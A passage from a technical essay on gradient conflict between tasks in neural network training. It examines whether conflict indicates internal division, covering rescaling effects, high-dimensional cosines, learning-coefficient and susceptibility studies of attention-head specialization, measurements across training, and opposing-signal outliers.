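The gradients on the shared weight $w$ have a cosine of −1 throughout training, while their inner product shrinks to zero along with the errors. They stay opposed because neither task can reach its target before the other. If task 2's output came down to its target while task 1's was still too low, only task 1 would be acting on $w$, and it would push $w$ up and lift task 2's output above its target again. Likewise, task 1's output can never rise past its target while task 2's is too high. The conflict lasts for the whole of training, yet the tasks do not develop separate parts.

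The two tasks in this example also have the same input and the same target, and they conflict only because their heads start at different sizes. This weakens the first step of the argument for a divided network, which takes conflict as evidence that tasks require different things of the same weights. In chemistry, Zhang and Cheng found that gradients do track how tasks are related, but they averaged over many measurements late in training. A single measurement may reflect only how the network happened to be initialized.

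The example has an obvious weakness, which is that the architecture forces the sharing. Both tasks have to pass through $w$ because there is no other route. It refutes the claim that lasting conflict must end in division, and it cannot refute the claim that conflict tends to produce division in networks with room to spare. With a second hidden weight, a solution that gives each task its own route would fit just as well as a shared one, and which of them training reached could depend on where it started. (The conserved quantity is also exact only for infinitely small steps. For ordinary steps, Du and colleagues prove an approximate version in one simpler problem, provided that the steps shrink over time.)

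### A sign that depends on scale

The inner product can change sign while everything the network does stays the same. One example uses a single hidden unit with output $v\max(0, w\cdot x)$, where $w$ and $x$ each have two entries. The unit is a ReLU, a common type that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Task A has the input $(1, 2)$ and task B the input $(1, -2)$. Both targets are 0, and the loss is again half the squared error.

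With $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = 1$, the output is 1 on both tasks. The gradients, with the two entries for $w$ first and the entry for $v$ last, are $g_A = (1, 2, 1)$ and $g_B = (1, -2, 1)$. Their inner product is $1 - 4 + 1 = -2$ and their cosine is −0.33, so the tasks conflict.

Now double $w$ and halve $v$. The hidden value is twice as large and $v$ scales it back down, so the output is the same for every possible input. The gradients, however, become $(0.5, 1, 2)$ and $(0.5, -1, 2)$. Their inner product is $0.25 - 1 + 4 = 3.25$ and their cosine is 0.62. In general, multiplying $w$ by $c$ and dividing $v$ by $c$ gives an inner product of $c^2 - 3/c^2$:

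| $c$ | $w$ | $v$ | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 2 | −11.75 | −0.58 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | −0.33 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 3.25 | 0.62 |

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) gives the general rule behind the table. Scaling up one layer of a ReLU network and scaling down the next by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged, but divides the first layer's gradient by that factor and multiplies the next layer's by it. Since rescaling can make the same function look flat or sharp, Dinh and colleagues argued that the flatness of the loss around a network's final weights could not by itself explain why the network generalizes well. The same reasoning applies to conflict. Silencing the hidden unit has the same effect on behaviour in every row of the table, so no ablation could distinguish a version in which the tasks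 conflict from one in which they agree.

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) generalizes the idea of equivalent weights. It groups together all weight settings that give the same outputs on a chosen set of inputs, and proves that these groups partition weight space, so we can treat each group as a single point. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) restates the construction. Something that varies within a group can still be a fact about the network, because a divided network and a unified one could give identical outputs and so belong to the same group. Rescaling is a safer basis for the argument, because it leaves each unit with the same inputs and role and changes only the size of the numbers that pass between units.

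The inner product of two gradients also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose two gradients over the same two weights are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$, with an inner product of −1. If a programmer stores the second weight at twice its value and has the network halve it before use, the gradients become $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the inner product is 0.5. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, distinguish this change of coordinates from rescaling. A change of coordinates describes the same network in a different way, whereas rescaling moves to different weights that compute the same function.

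For coordinates they offer a remedy. A metric is a matrix $G$ that specifies how to measure lengths and angles in weight space. With the metric written out, the inner product of two task gradients is

$$\nabla L_A^{\top}\, G^{-1}\, \nabla L_B ,$$

and if one converts $G$ along with everything else, its value is the same in any coordinates. The usual formula leaves $G$ out because it silently assumes the ordinary Euclidean metric, for which $G$ is the identity matrix.

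Kristiadi and colleagues leave rescaling to future work, but in the example a suitable metric handles it too. This metric multiplies the part of the inner product that comes from $w$ by $\|w\|^2$, and the part that comes from $v$ by $v^2$. The first row of calculations then gives $1\times(-3) + 1\times 1 = -2$, and the doubled-and-halved version gives $4\times(-0.75) + 0.25\times 4 = -2$, so the sign no longer depends on scale.

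The adjusted number, however, does not predict what plain gradient descent will do. In the version with $w = (2, 0)$, a small ordinary step on task A lowers task B's loss, whatever the adjusted inner product is. One has to choose between a measure that stays the same for equivalent networks and one that correctly predicts the next step of training. People normally report the second kind as gradient conflict.

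The forecast also depends on the training method. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that Adam, one of the most widely used methods, implies its own metric because it divides each entry of the gradient by roughly that entry's recent size. In the original version of the example, these sizes are $(1, 2, 1)$, so a step on task A moves all three weights equally. Its first-order effect on B's loss is then $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$, although the raw gradients' cosine of −0.33 would have predicted harm.

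A defender can fairly answer that nobody rescales a network halfway through training. Du and colleagues' theorem says that gradient flow conserves $\|w\|^2 - v^2$, which is 0 in the second row of the table and 3.75 in the third, so training by gradient flow cannot move a network from one row to another. The scale of the weights therefore comes from initialization, and common initialization schemes keep the layers roughly in balance. Comparisons between task pairs can still be informative when the architecture, initialization and training method are the same, as they were in the chemistry datasets. The rescaling argument counts against treating the sign as an absolute test of whether a network is divided or unified.

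### Near-zero cosines in large networks

Two directions picked at random in a space of many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the near-zero cosines often measured in large networks are not by themselves a sign that the tasks use different parts. If we take one direction as the first coordinate axis, its cosine with a random vector of length 1 is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, which must be $1/d$, so the cosine has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the same figure, and *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) works out the full distribution of angles among many random directions.

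For a network with ten billion weights, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.00001. Unrelated gradients would have a cosine of about that size even if every weight mattered to both tasks. The cosine would also be negative half the time, so conflict at 50% of training steps is what one would expect from two tasks with unrelated gradients.

In Zhu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the weight changes that reinforcement learning made for different tasks were practically orthogonal. Unrelated changes spread over all the weights would be practically orthogonal too, so the angle alone does not show that the tasks changed different weights. Checking that requires comparing which weights changed for each task.

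Noise pushes measured cosines further towards zero. Researchers usually estimate a task gradient from a small batch of examples. If the random error in each estimate is $r$ times as long as the true gradient, and the errors are independent, the noise lengthens both vectors without changing their expected inner product, so the cosine shrinks by a factor of about $1 + r^2$. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs, the error in a gradient from a single example was at least six times as long as the full gradient. At $r = 6$, a true cosine of −0.6 would be measured as about −0.016. Larger batches reduce this effect because $r^2$ is inversely proportional to batch size.

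However, the formula $1/\sqrt{d}$ is a poor test of significance because gradients are not random directions. A task gradient may be concentrated in a small fraction of the weights, or may vary within far fewer dimensions than the network has weights. If the effective number of dimensions is 10,000, cosines of about 0.01 will occur by chance, a thousand times larger than with ten billion dimensions. It is safer to measure the cosines that occur by chance in the same network, for instance by assigning examples to tasks at random.

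The argument also works in only one direction. In a ten-billion-weight network, a cosine of −0.1 between noiseless gradients would be 10,000 times the typical size for random directions. It would be strong evidence that the two tasks are related through shared weights, again the opposite of what someone looking for separate parts would want to conclude.

### Could conflict cause a later division?

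The best objection to this view is that it treats conflict as a symptom of a model's internal structure when it might be a cause, and a cause can disappear after it has had its effect. For instance, early conflict could have divided the face-and-object networks of Dobs and colleagues and then disappeared.

Early joint training can have lasting effects. Mueller and colleagues compared networks trained on one task with networks trained on several, at points where their training losses were similar. Differences in accuracy on new examples appeared early and usually persisted. On a set of clothing images, they were visible when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value. These results make it harder to dismiss early conflict as temporary, although the differences are in accuracy rather than structure, and whether conflict accounts for them is a separate question.

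Ordinary training even contains a mechanism that acts on conflict. Suppose that the network takes a step on A and then a step on B, both of size $\alpha$. The step on B starts from weights that the step on A has already moved, so its gradient is approximately $g_B - \alpha H_B g_A$, where the matrix $H_B$ holds the second derivatives of B's loss. Averaging over the two possible orders, and keeping terms up to $\alpha^2$, the pair of steps has the same effect as one step of size $\alpha$ on the loss

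$$L_A + L_B - \frac{\alpha}{2}\, g_A \cdot g_B .$$

Taking turns therefore adds a slight pull towards weights where the inner product is larger. Reptile, an earlier method, takes ordinary gradient steps on several batches in a row. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting* relies on an expansion of this kind for Reptile and aims to make the pull strong enough to be useful.

The pull against conflict can favour shared weights over separate parts, though. A negative inner product rises to zero if the tasks move onto different weights, but it rises above zero if the shared weights come to serve both tasks in the same way, and the extra term favours the higher value. A network that learned to multiply one weight by a task cue, as in the earlier toy example, would do better on this term than a network that split into separate parts. The pull is also proportional to the step size, and it acts between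 tasks only if they take turns, because a single step on the summed loss of both tasks contains no such term.

The objection therefore remains a hypothesis about particular networks, and testing it requires evidence other than the sign of an inner product. In the three-weight network, the tasks conflicted as strongly as possible throughout training but never separated. To show that conflict caused a network to divide, a researcher would have to find that the conflict came first, on the same weights that later divided. Measurements of conflict over the course of training can help with this. The researcher would also have to reduce the conflict without changing the tasks or the architecture, and find that the resulting network was less divided.

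## The view that training history reveals structure when other quantities are measured

The angle between two gradients may be poor evidence about a finished network while other records of its training are good evidence. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra makes the general case for studying such records. The title is Saphra's term for examining only a model's final state and ignoring how it developed. A structure in a trained network might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it was useful only early in training, or it might be a side effect that never had a use. Someone who sees only the final model can easily invent a purpose for it.

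Saphra's own example is a set of text classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. They fell into clusters that generalized differently. Training might have trapped some models in a worse region of weight space, or those models might have been moving more slowly towards the better cluster. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by using checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), but not from the final models alone. Models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it over time, although some others moved to the better one. Saphra accepts that observing training is not always enough, because "causal claims require interventions".

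### The local learning coefficient

Most of the work on this view relies on the local learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Take a network's trained weights and all the nearby settings whose loss is higher by at most a small tolerance $\epsilon$. As the tolerance tightens, the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of these nearly-as-good settings shrinks. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, it shrinks as a power of the tolerance,

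$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$.

For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the settings whose loss is within the tolerance $\epsilon$ form an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With the flatter loss $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. The coefficient therefore counts, in a sense, the directions in which the loss constrains the weights, with flatter directions counting for less.

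The toy networks with targets of 1 and −1 show how the coefficient $\lambda$ could add information that gradients lack. The network with separate weights has a total loss of $(w_A-1)^2 + (w_B+1)^2$, which constrains two directions, so $\lambda = 1$. The network in which the task cue multiplies one weight has a loss of $2(w-1)^2$, which constrains one direction, so $\lambda = 1/2$. After training, the task gradients are zero in both networks, but $\lambda$ still differs. Rescaling the weights can flip the sign of an inner product between task gradients, but it doesn't change $\lambda$ because it multiplies all the volumes by the same constant. However, the number of constrained directions doesn't show which task each direction serves.

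Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Researchers instead let the weights wander from their trained values $w^*$, using gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the start. The estimate is the average rise in loss, scaled up:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ controls how far the noise can push the loss up.

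Theory also gives a reason to expect learning in stages. In Bayesian learning from $n$ examples, the probability of the region around a solution is roughly $e^{-F}$, with $F = nL + \lambda\log n$, where $L$ is the solution's loss and the coefficient $\lambda$ measures its complexity. A simple, inaccurate solution has the lower $F$ when $n$ is small, and a more complex, accurate one has the lower $F$ when $n$ is large. If the second solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its coefficient is higher by 10, the change happens at about 9,100 examples. Training by gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so the argument applies to it only as an analogy.

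### Stages and specialized heads

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the analogy to divide the training of a language model with about 3 million weights into intervals. The model had two layers of eight attention heads, components that select earlier parts of a text to use in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers placed a boundary wherever the estimated coefficient levelled off, then checked what had changed in the model in each interval.

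| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and uses word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, so after "the cat … the" they favour "cat". They depend on the previous-token heads, and the two kinds of head together make up the induction circuit. The heads that later formed this circuit began passing information to each other between steps 900 and 6,500, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any sign of it.

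Despite the word "drives" in their title, Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to establish a causal connection between the coefficient and the model's structure. They also do not claim that other models go through the same stages. They have no full explanation for why the estimated coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, since it rises in the usual theoretical examples.

A refined version of the coefficient applies to one component at a time. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, varied one head's weights while keeping all the other weights fixed. The curves of the heads' coefficients over training were similar at first and then diverged. Sorting the curves automatically by shape gave the same groups as classifying the heads by what they did: previous-token heads, a current-token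 head, induction heads, and heads that had memorized common sequences. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more sequences tended to have higher coefficients.

Measuring the loss on only some of the data refines the coefficient further. The two induction heads ended with nearly the same coefficient on the full training data, but one head's was clearly higher on computer code. Ablating that head mostly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which fits with that head being partly specialized in code.

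These results depended on training history more than the definition of the coefficient might suggest. Wang and colleagues write that they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone. They also found first-layer heads that had memorized simple sequences by step 8,500 and later supported second-layer heads on harder ones, such as nested brackets. Ablating one of these heads harmed different predictions at step 8,500 than at the end of training. The coefficient estimates are less secure, because the method assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the heads' coefficients more than their sizes.

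*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. In a simple gridworld, an agent's regret fell in sharp steps while its coefficient rose.

### Probing a network by shifting its data

The coefficient measures how tightly training constrains a component. To find out which data are responsible, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how one component's freedom changes when the training data shift slightly towards some other data, such as code or a single token in context. Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in overall loss when only component $C$'s weights wander, and $L_B$ the loss on the data of interest. The susceptibility is then

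$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\; L_B - L).$$

When the value is negative, changes to the component that raise the overall loss tend to raise $L_B$ even more, as expected if the component helps to predict B. A positive value suggests that the component hinders those predictions.

Covariances of this kind are closely related to gradient conflict. Suppose that all the weights wander by a small random displacement with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Each loss changes by about its gradient times the displacement, so

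$$\mathrm{Cov}(L_A, L_B) \approx \sigma^2\, g_A\cdot g_B .$$

Two tasks with conflicting gradients therefore have losses that tend to move in opposite directions under small random changes to the weights. When training reaches a minimum of A's loss, $g_A$ is zero, and so is the gradient term in the covariance. The leading term is then $\tfrac12\sigma^4\,\mathrm{tr}(H_A H_B)$, where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the matrices of second derivatives of the two losses. If both losses are at a minimum, this term is zero only when the tasks constrain directions at right angles to each other. So the covariance can reflect shared weights even after the gradients vanish, but it does not show that the tasks share a computation.

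Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for every head in the same 3-million-weight model and looked for the main patterns of variation among them. The strongest pattern, which related to where words begin and end, accounted for over 95% of the variation in each layer but was nearly the same for all heads. The next accounted for only 1.83% in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. It separated the induction circuit's heads from all the others in four models trained from different seeds. This is a real success, but researchers already knew about the circuit and could recognize it in a small part of the variation.

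Later work looked for less familiar structure. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked susceptibilities through training and found a previously unknown structure for predicting spaces and line breaks. Development was very similar across the four seeds. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, studied Pythia-14M, a 14-million-weight model from a family of open language models with public checkpoints. They found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities, including clusters for mathematical notation and code. Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into interpretable parts. The clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

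The strongest evidence comes from interventions. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) used susceptibilities to choose changes to the training data and then trained new models. Its first experiment changed the loss weight of tokens that mostly completed repeated sequences. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of four, they formed sooner, and models often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. Many theories would predict this, however, because training does little to teach a model to predict repeats if doing so doesn't reduce the loss.

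A second experiment is harder to dismiss. Wang and Murfet trained small networks to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data fit two rules equally well: checking the nesting, or only checking that there are as many left parentheses as right ones. On strings left out of training, a network that learned the nesting rule has accuracy near 1, and one that learned the counting rule has accuracy near 0. They trained 100 networks on each of three datasets. Networks trained on the original data averaged 0.310 on the omitted strings. When Wang and Murfet added training strings chosen to raise the coefficient of the nesting solution, the average fell to 0.004, and all 100 networks learned to count. Adding strings chosen to raise the coefficient of the counting solution instead increased the average to 0.497.

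Both rules reject all the added strings, so the new data changed which rule the networks learned without favouring either rule's answers. The last result was meant to come from a rise in the counting solution's coefficient, but both coefficients fell, and the nesting solution's fell much further.

### An outside test at a billion weights

Researchers at Timaeus wrote or co-wrote all of this work on the coefficient and susceptibilities, so an independent test matters more. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) first used interventions alone to identify the 26 of Pythia-1B's 144 components that match brackets, then measured the shape of the loss around every component's weights at 154 checkpoints.

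At the last checkpoint, the estimated coefficients ranked the components in much the same order as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. Over training, the effect of ablating a component also tended to grow as the loss around it became more sharply curved, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of that agreement came from a trend common to the whole model, since pairing each component's curvature with the model's median ablation effect, instead of its own, gave nearly the same correlation, 0.50. On natural text containing brackets, where nobody had identified the circuit, the correlation at the last checkpoint was only 0.16.

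Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual estimator. In Pythia-1B, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it measured the loss at some distance from the trained network. When they kept the weights close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. The coefficient may still provide information that curvature does not in other models, since Hoogland and colleagues had found that curvature did not reveal the stage boundaries in a small model trained on regression problems.

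Redundancy is another difficulty. The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer can partly substitute for one another. Changes in their combined curvature tracked the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71) but not the effect of ablating all eight together (0.03). Measuring parts one at a time could therefore miss a mechanism spread over several redundant parts.

### A model's first 165 steps

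None of these experiments recorded what happens to separate tasks from one training step to the next. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, did this for Pythia-410M, which they trained from scratch twice. After each step, they tested the model on 14 tasks: eight of language, two of reasoning about other people's beliefs and four of physical reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differ in one place and have different correct answers. A neuron's score on a task was

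$$\text{(difference in its activity between the prompts)} \times \text{(effect of its activity on the answer)},$$

a method that Han and colleagues had used to map finished models. Li and Li listed the 983 top-scoring neurons for each task, 1% of the total, and measured overlap as the fraction of a list that two tasks shared.

The main comparison involved three tasks on matching words like "this" and "these" to a singular or plural noun. One used regular nouns, another used irregular nouns, and the third placed an adjective before the noun. Before any training, the regular and irregular tasks already had an overlap of 0.153, about 3.6 times Li and Li's baseline of 0.042. That baseline is the average overlap of the adjective task with each of the other two after one step.

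This is less surprising than it sounds, because the regular and irregular tasks are almost the same task, and even a random network responds similarly to similar inputs. The baseline also rests on an unusual case, because no first-layer neuron scored on the adjective task, while the other two tasks drew about 40% of their lists from that layer. Li and Li write that there are no circuits at step 0, only a statistical alignment between the inputs, random features and the output. Only about 10% to 22% of the neurons on a task's list at step 85 had been on it at step 1. The network started with a tendency for certain tasks to overlap, much more than with a fixed set of neurons for them.

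The overlap between the regular and irregular tasks then rose in two jumps, at similar times in both runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First jump in overlap | +0.080 (steps 23–25) | +0.067 (steps 18–19) |
| Second jump in overlap | +0.142 (steps 74–75) | +0.154 (steps 79–80) |
| Deepest dip in gradient agreement | −0.114 | −0.059 |

The second jump in run 2 raised the overlap above one half. The learning rate rose steadily during training and more than tripled between the jumps, while the second jump was only a little more than twice the size of the first. Li and Li conclude that the learning rate does not explain the second jump, but they did not try another schedule. The exact sizes are also somewhat uncertain. Measurements in run 2 alternated between two slots on odd and even steps, which adds a false two-step rhythm, and around step 115 the overlap dropped by 0.15 and immediately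 recovered for unknown reasons.

Throughout training, the neurons shared by the regular and irregular tasks received more total gradient than the adjective task's neurons, 2.25 times as much early on and 2.73 times as much later. Yet the optimizer's updates to the two groups were about equal in size, as were their weights. The optimizer was a variant of Adam, which rescales gradients so that neurons with consistently larger ones don't get larger updates.

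The result on conflict bears most directly on the divided-network view. In run 1, the tasks' gradients came to disagree more on the shared neurons than on random sets of neurons while the shared set was growing, and agreed again after it shrank. In run 2, the dips in agreement were only a third to a half as deep and never went significantly below the random sets, and the shared set shrank little. Both runs still went through two jumps to a high overlap.

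Li and Li conclude that avoiding interference cannot be the origin of the partition. This argument is sound for step 0, but the divided-network view is mainly about what separates tasks later in training. The muted cycle in run 2 is better evidence against that view, since similar overlap developed with little conflict. But there were only two runs, and they differed in numerical precision and perhaps in other settings. The experiment also lasted at most 165 steps, compared with 143,000 for the public Pythia models, and the main findings concern one kind of grammar in a fairly small model. Overlap stayed well above the baseline only among the language tasks, which were the only ones the model was learning. Li and Li also did not intervene on the gradients, so the gap in supply could have caused the adjective task's slower learning, resulted from it, or resulted from how often each kind of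 phrase occurs in the data.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of the developmental and divided-network views agree that training can split a network into specialized parts and leave evidence of the split, but they disagree about what to measure. Hoogland and colleagues trained their model on a single loss, for predicting the next token, and its heads specialized even though nobody had divided the data into tasks. A defender of the divided-network view could reply that repeated sequences, brackets and common phrases are effectively separate tasks, and that their gradients may have conflicted. The published comparisons are between the coefficient and ablation or curvature, so they do not show that the coefficient detects division better than the angle between task gradients would.

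The developmental view is compatible with the view that conflict describes only the path of learning, in that on both a negative inner product does not settle a network's final structure. They differ on whether the path is otherwise uninformative. The path can show things that the final weights would not, such as the change of role in some first-layer heads. Much of the other evidence depends less on training history than it appears to, because one can estimate both the coefficient and susceptibilities from a single checkpoint. That evidence supports the claim that the loss around a network's weights reflects its structure, which could be true even if the route to those weights did not matter.

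Susceptibilities could be used to begin searching for a goal-general optimizer in an agent with many goals. A component that plans for every goal should respond when the training data shift towards any of them, while a habit tied to one goal should respond mainly to shifts towards that goal. But a wall detector used for every goal would also respond broadly, so a broad response could only identify components that might be planners.

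## How long conflict lasts and whether it is peculiar to different tasks

Gradient conflict would be better evidence that a trained network is divided by task if it lasted throughout training and arose between tasks but not within a single task. Brief conflict might have no lasting effect on the network's structure. And if the gradients from two photographs of cats conflict as strongly as those from two tasks, the same reasoning would imply that the network also handles the two photographs in separate parts.

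### Conflict over the course of training

In *PiKE*, a paper on choosing the mix of training data, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured gradient conflict while pretraining two language models. One had a billion weights and trained on web text in six languages. The other had 750 million weights and trained on English text from six sources, including Wikipedia, books, news and forums. Over 120,000 training steps, the cosines between the gradients of different languages or sources started high and then fell. Between languages they seldom went below −0.1, and the gradients of closely related languages, such as English and German, aligned well. Between the English sources the cosines stayed mostly positive.

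Li and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict is rare in large language models, though they describe it as common in vision and in small language models. One of their tests is consistent with this conclusion. They tried Yu and colleagues' projection method, which changes an update only when gradients conflict, on a smaller model of English and Hindi, and it did about as well as plain joint training.

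The reason the cosines fell is less clear. The languages may have begun to require different updates once the network had learned what they have in common. But if the common part of the gradients shrinks as the network learns it, while the noise from sampling batches does not, the measured cosines fall even if the updates the languages require differ no more than before. If six gradients of equal length cancelled completely, their average pairwise cosine would be −0.2. These models were therefore still some way from the balance that the stationarity argument describes, unless noise obscured it.

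Conflict followed a different course in the video model that Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained in *TRINITY* to find three kinds of highlight: events, emotional faces and scenery. The cosines between the three tasks' gradients were negative early in training and then settled near zero. Adding a method designed to reduce conflict made the early swings smaller but did not change where the cosines settled.

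The network's design and the choice of tasks could explain why early conflict gave way to separation, as the divided-network view also predicts. The designers gave each task its own branch beside one that all three share, so task-specific learning could happen outside the shared branch from the first step. The tasks also have little to do with one another. In the 78 videos from one collection that had both emotional and scenic highlights, the two kinds overlapped in time by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each task's gradient also came from its own batch of videos. Gradients for such tasks would probably end up nearly orthogonal however the network was organized.

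In other networks, conflict does persist. *FISHER* (2026) describes a network that identifies aquatic species and outlines the animal in the picture. When the two tasks shared the network in the ordinary way, a moving average of the cosine between their gradients repeatedly fell below zero. The researchers then blocked the species gradient from directly changing the features used for outlines and body traits, and the cosine became mostly positive. The persistent conflict had not produced this separation, so the researchers had to impose it.

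Conflict can also come and go between tasks that mostly agree. *MTV* (2026) jointly trained one image encoder to relate images to text, learn from unlabelled images, locate objects and estimate depth.

| Pair of objectives | Average cosine | Batches with a negative cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Text and unlabelled images | 0.18 | 21.4% |
| Text and object location | 0.24 | 17.8% |
| Unlabelled images and depth | 0.14 | 24.1% |
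| Object location and depth | 0.27 | 15.9% |

The last column is the conflict rate, which *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) defines as the fraction of recorded steps with a negative inner product. If the cosines follow a bell curve, these figures imply standard deviations of about 0.20 to 0.27, at least as large as the averages. A single batch would therefore have had roughly a one-in-five chance of showing conflict between objectives that agree on average.

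It is also easy to mistake noise for conflict. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) tracked the gradients for an alloy's electrical resistivity and its hardness over 200 passes through the data, with five random seeds. The cosine between them averaged −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028. The paper interprets the minus sign as a hint of slight conflict, but the average is 140 times smaller than the spread.

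Conflict therefore has no typical duration. These measurements cover only gradients, so they cannot show whether the networks in which conflict lasted also ended up more divided internally.

### Conflict between samples of one task

Most studies of gradient conflict measure it between tasks but not within a single task. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*. They argue that even recognizing one cat can amount to multi-task learning. If one photograph shows only the cat's eyes behind a plant and another shows only its paws, the network has to learn to detect both eyes and paws.

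They used three collections of images. Cityscapes has street scenes, with the tasks of labelling every pixel and estimating depth. NYUv2 has indoor scenes and adds the task of estimating surface orientation. CelebA has faces labelled with 40 attributes, such as wavy hair or a hat. Every five training steps, they computed cosines between gradients on the shared weights, both for different tasks on the same image and for different images on the same task.

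On Cityscapes, the variation between tasks lay entirely within the variation between images, while on CelebA the reverse was mostly true. In all the experiments, two gradients conflicted on a similar proportion of individual weights whether they came from different tasks or different images. Elich and colleagues found no consistent evidence that conflict in direction is a problem specific to training on several tasks, and they note that it can be more pronounced between samples than between tasks.

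They call the comparison a coarse indicator, and it is, because a new image changes the whole input while a new task on the same image leaves it unchanged. Gradients from single images are also noisy, which widens the range of cosines. When they averaged over a batch of images, or over all the tasks, the range narrowed in some cases, but the overall findings held. DeepLabV3+ seemed to have a narrower range of cosines, both between tasks and between images, than the other network they tried on scenes, which has fewer task-specific weights.

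Gradients did differ more in length between tasks than between images. The similarity measure $\Phi$, which is 1 for gradients of equal length, was lower on average between tasks in every setting, and the gap stayed about the same throughout training. Part of this gap may come from the units used in the losses. Suppose the gradients for pixel labels and for depth are equally long when the network predicts depth in metres, and the depth loss is the absolute error. If the network predicts centimetres instead, the depth gradient on the shared weights becomes 100 times as long and $\Phi$ drops from 1 to 0.02. Units can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared between the CelebA attributes, which all use the same kind of loss.

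A difference in length between two gradients is not evidence that they act on separate parts of the model. The gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(100, 0)$ also have a $\Phi$ of 0.02, but both act only on the first weight.

### Planes, sky and loss spikes

A small number of unusual examples can cause strong conflict within a single task. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for every step so that sampling noise could not explain the results. After a step, they picked out the images whose loss had risen or fallen most and sorted them by eye. The images formed pairs of opposing groups. One pair was planes and other things with a blue sky behind them, and another was cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights. A step that lowered the loss on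 one group of a pair raised it on the other by a similar amount.

Their explanation is that a bright blue background produces a large signal even in an untrained network, which has no features yet for telling a bird from a plane. The fastest way to reduce the loss is to treat sky as evidence for "plane", up to the point where the gain on planes balances the harm on other images with sky. The loss forms a narrow valley along the direction in weight space that strengthens this association, because the loss on other sky images rises steeply on one side and the loss on planes rises on the other. At the bottom of the valley, the two groups' gradients cancel in that direction.

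Training then continues along the valley floor and strengthens more useful features, but it amplifies the network's response to sky as well. The same small change in how the network uses sky now has a larger effect on its predictions, so the valley gets steeper. If the curvature across the valley is $\lambda$ and the step size is $\alpha$, one step of gradient descent takes a displacement $x$ from the floor to

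$$x' = (1 - \alpha\lambda)\,x .$$

When $\alpha\lambda$ is below 2, the displacement shrinks. Above 2, every step overshoots the floor and lands further up the opposite side. At $\alpha\lambda = 2.2$, each step multiplies the displacement by −1.2, so after ten steps it is about six times larger. In practice, training often stays close to this threshold for a long time without diverging, a regime that researchers call the edge of stability.

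As the oscillation grows, one step makes "plane" more likely for every image with sky, which raises the loss on sky images without planes. The next step makes "plane" less likely, which raises the loss on planes. The overall loss hardly changes at first because so few images are involved, but eventually it spikes. Then either the network comes to rely less on sky, which flattens the valley, or the weights jump to a different region.

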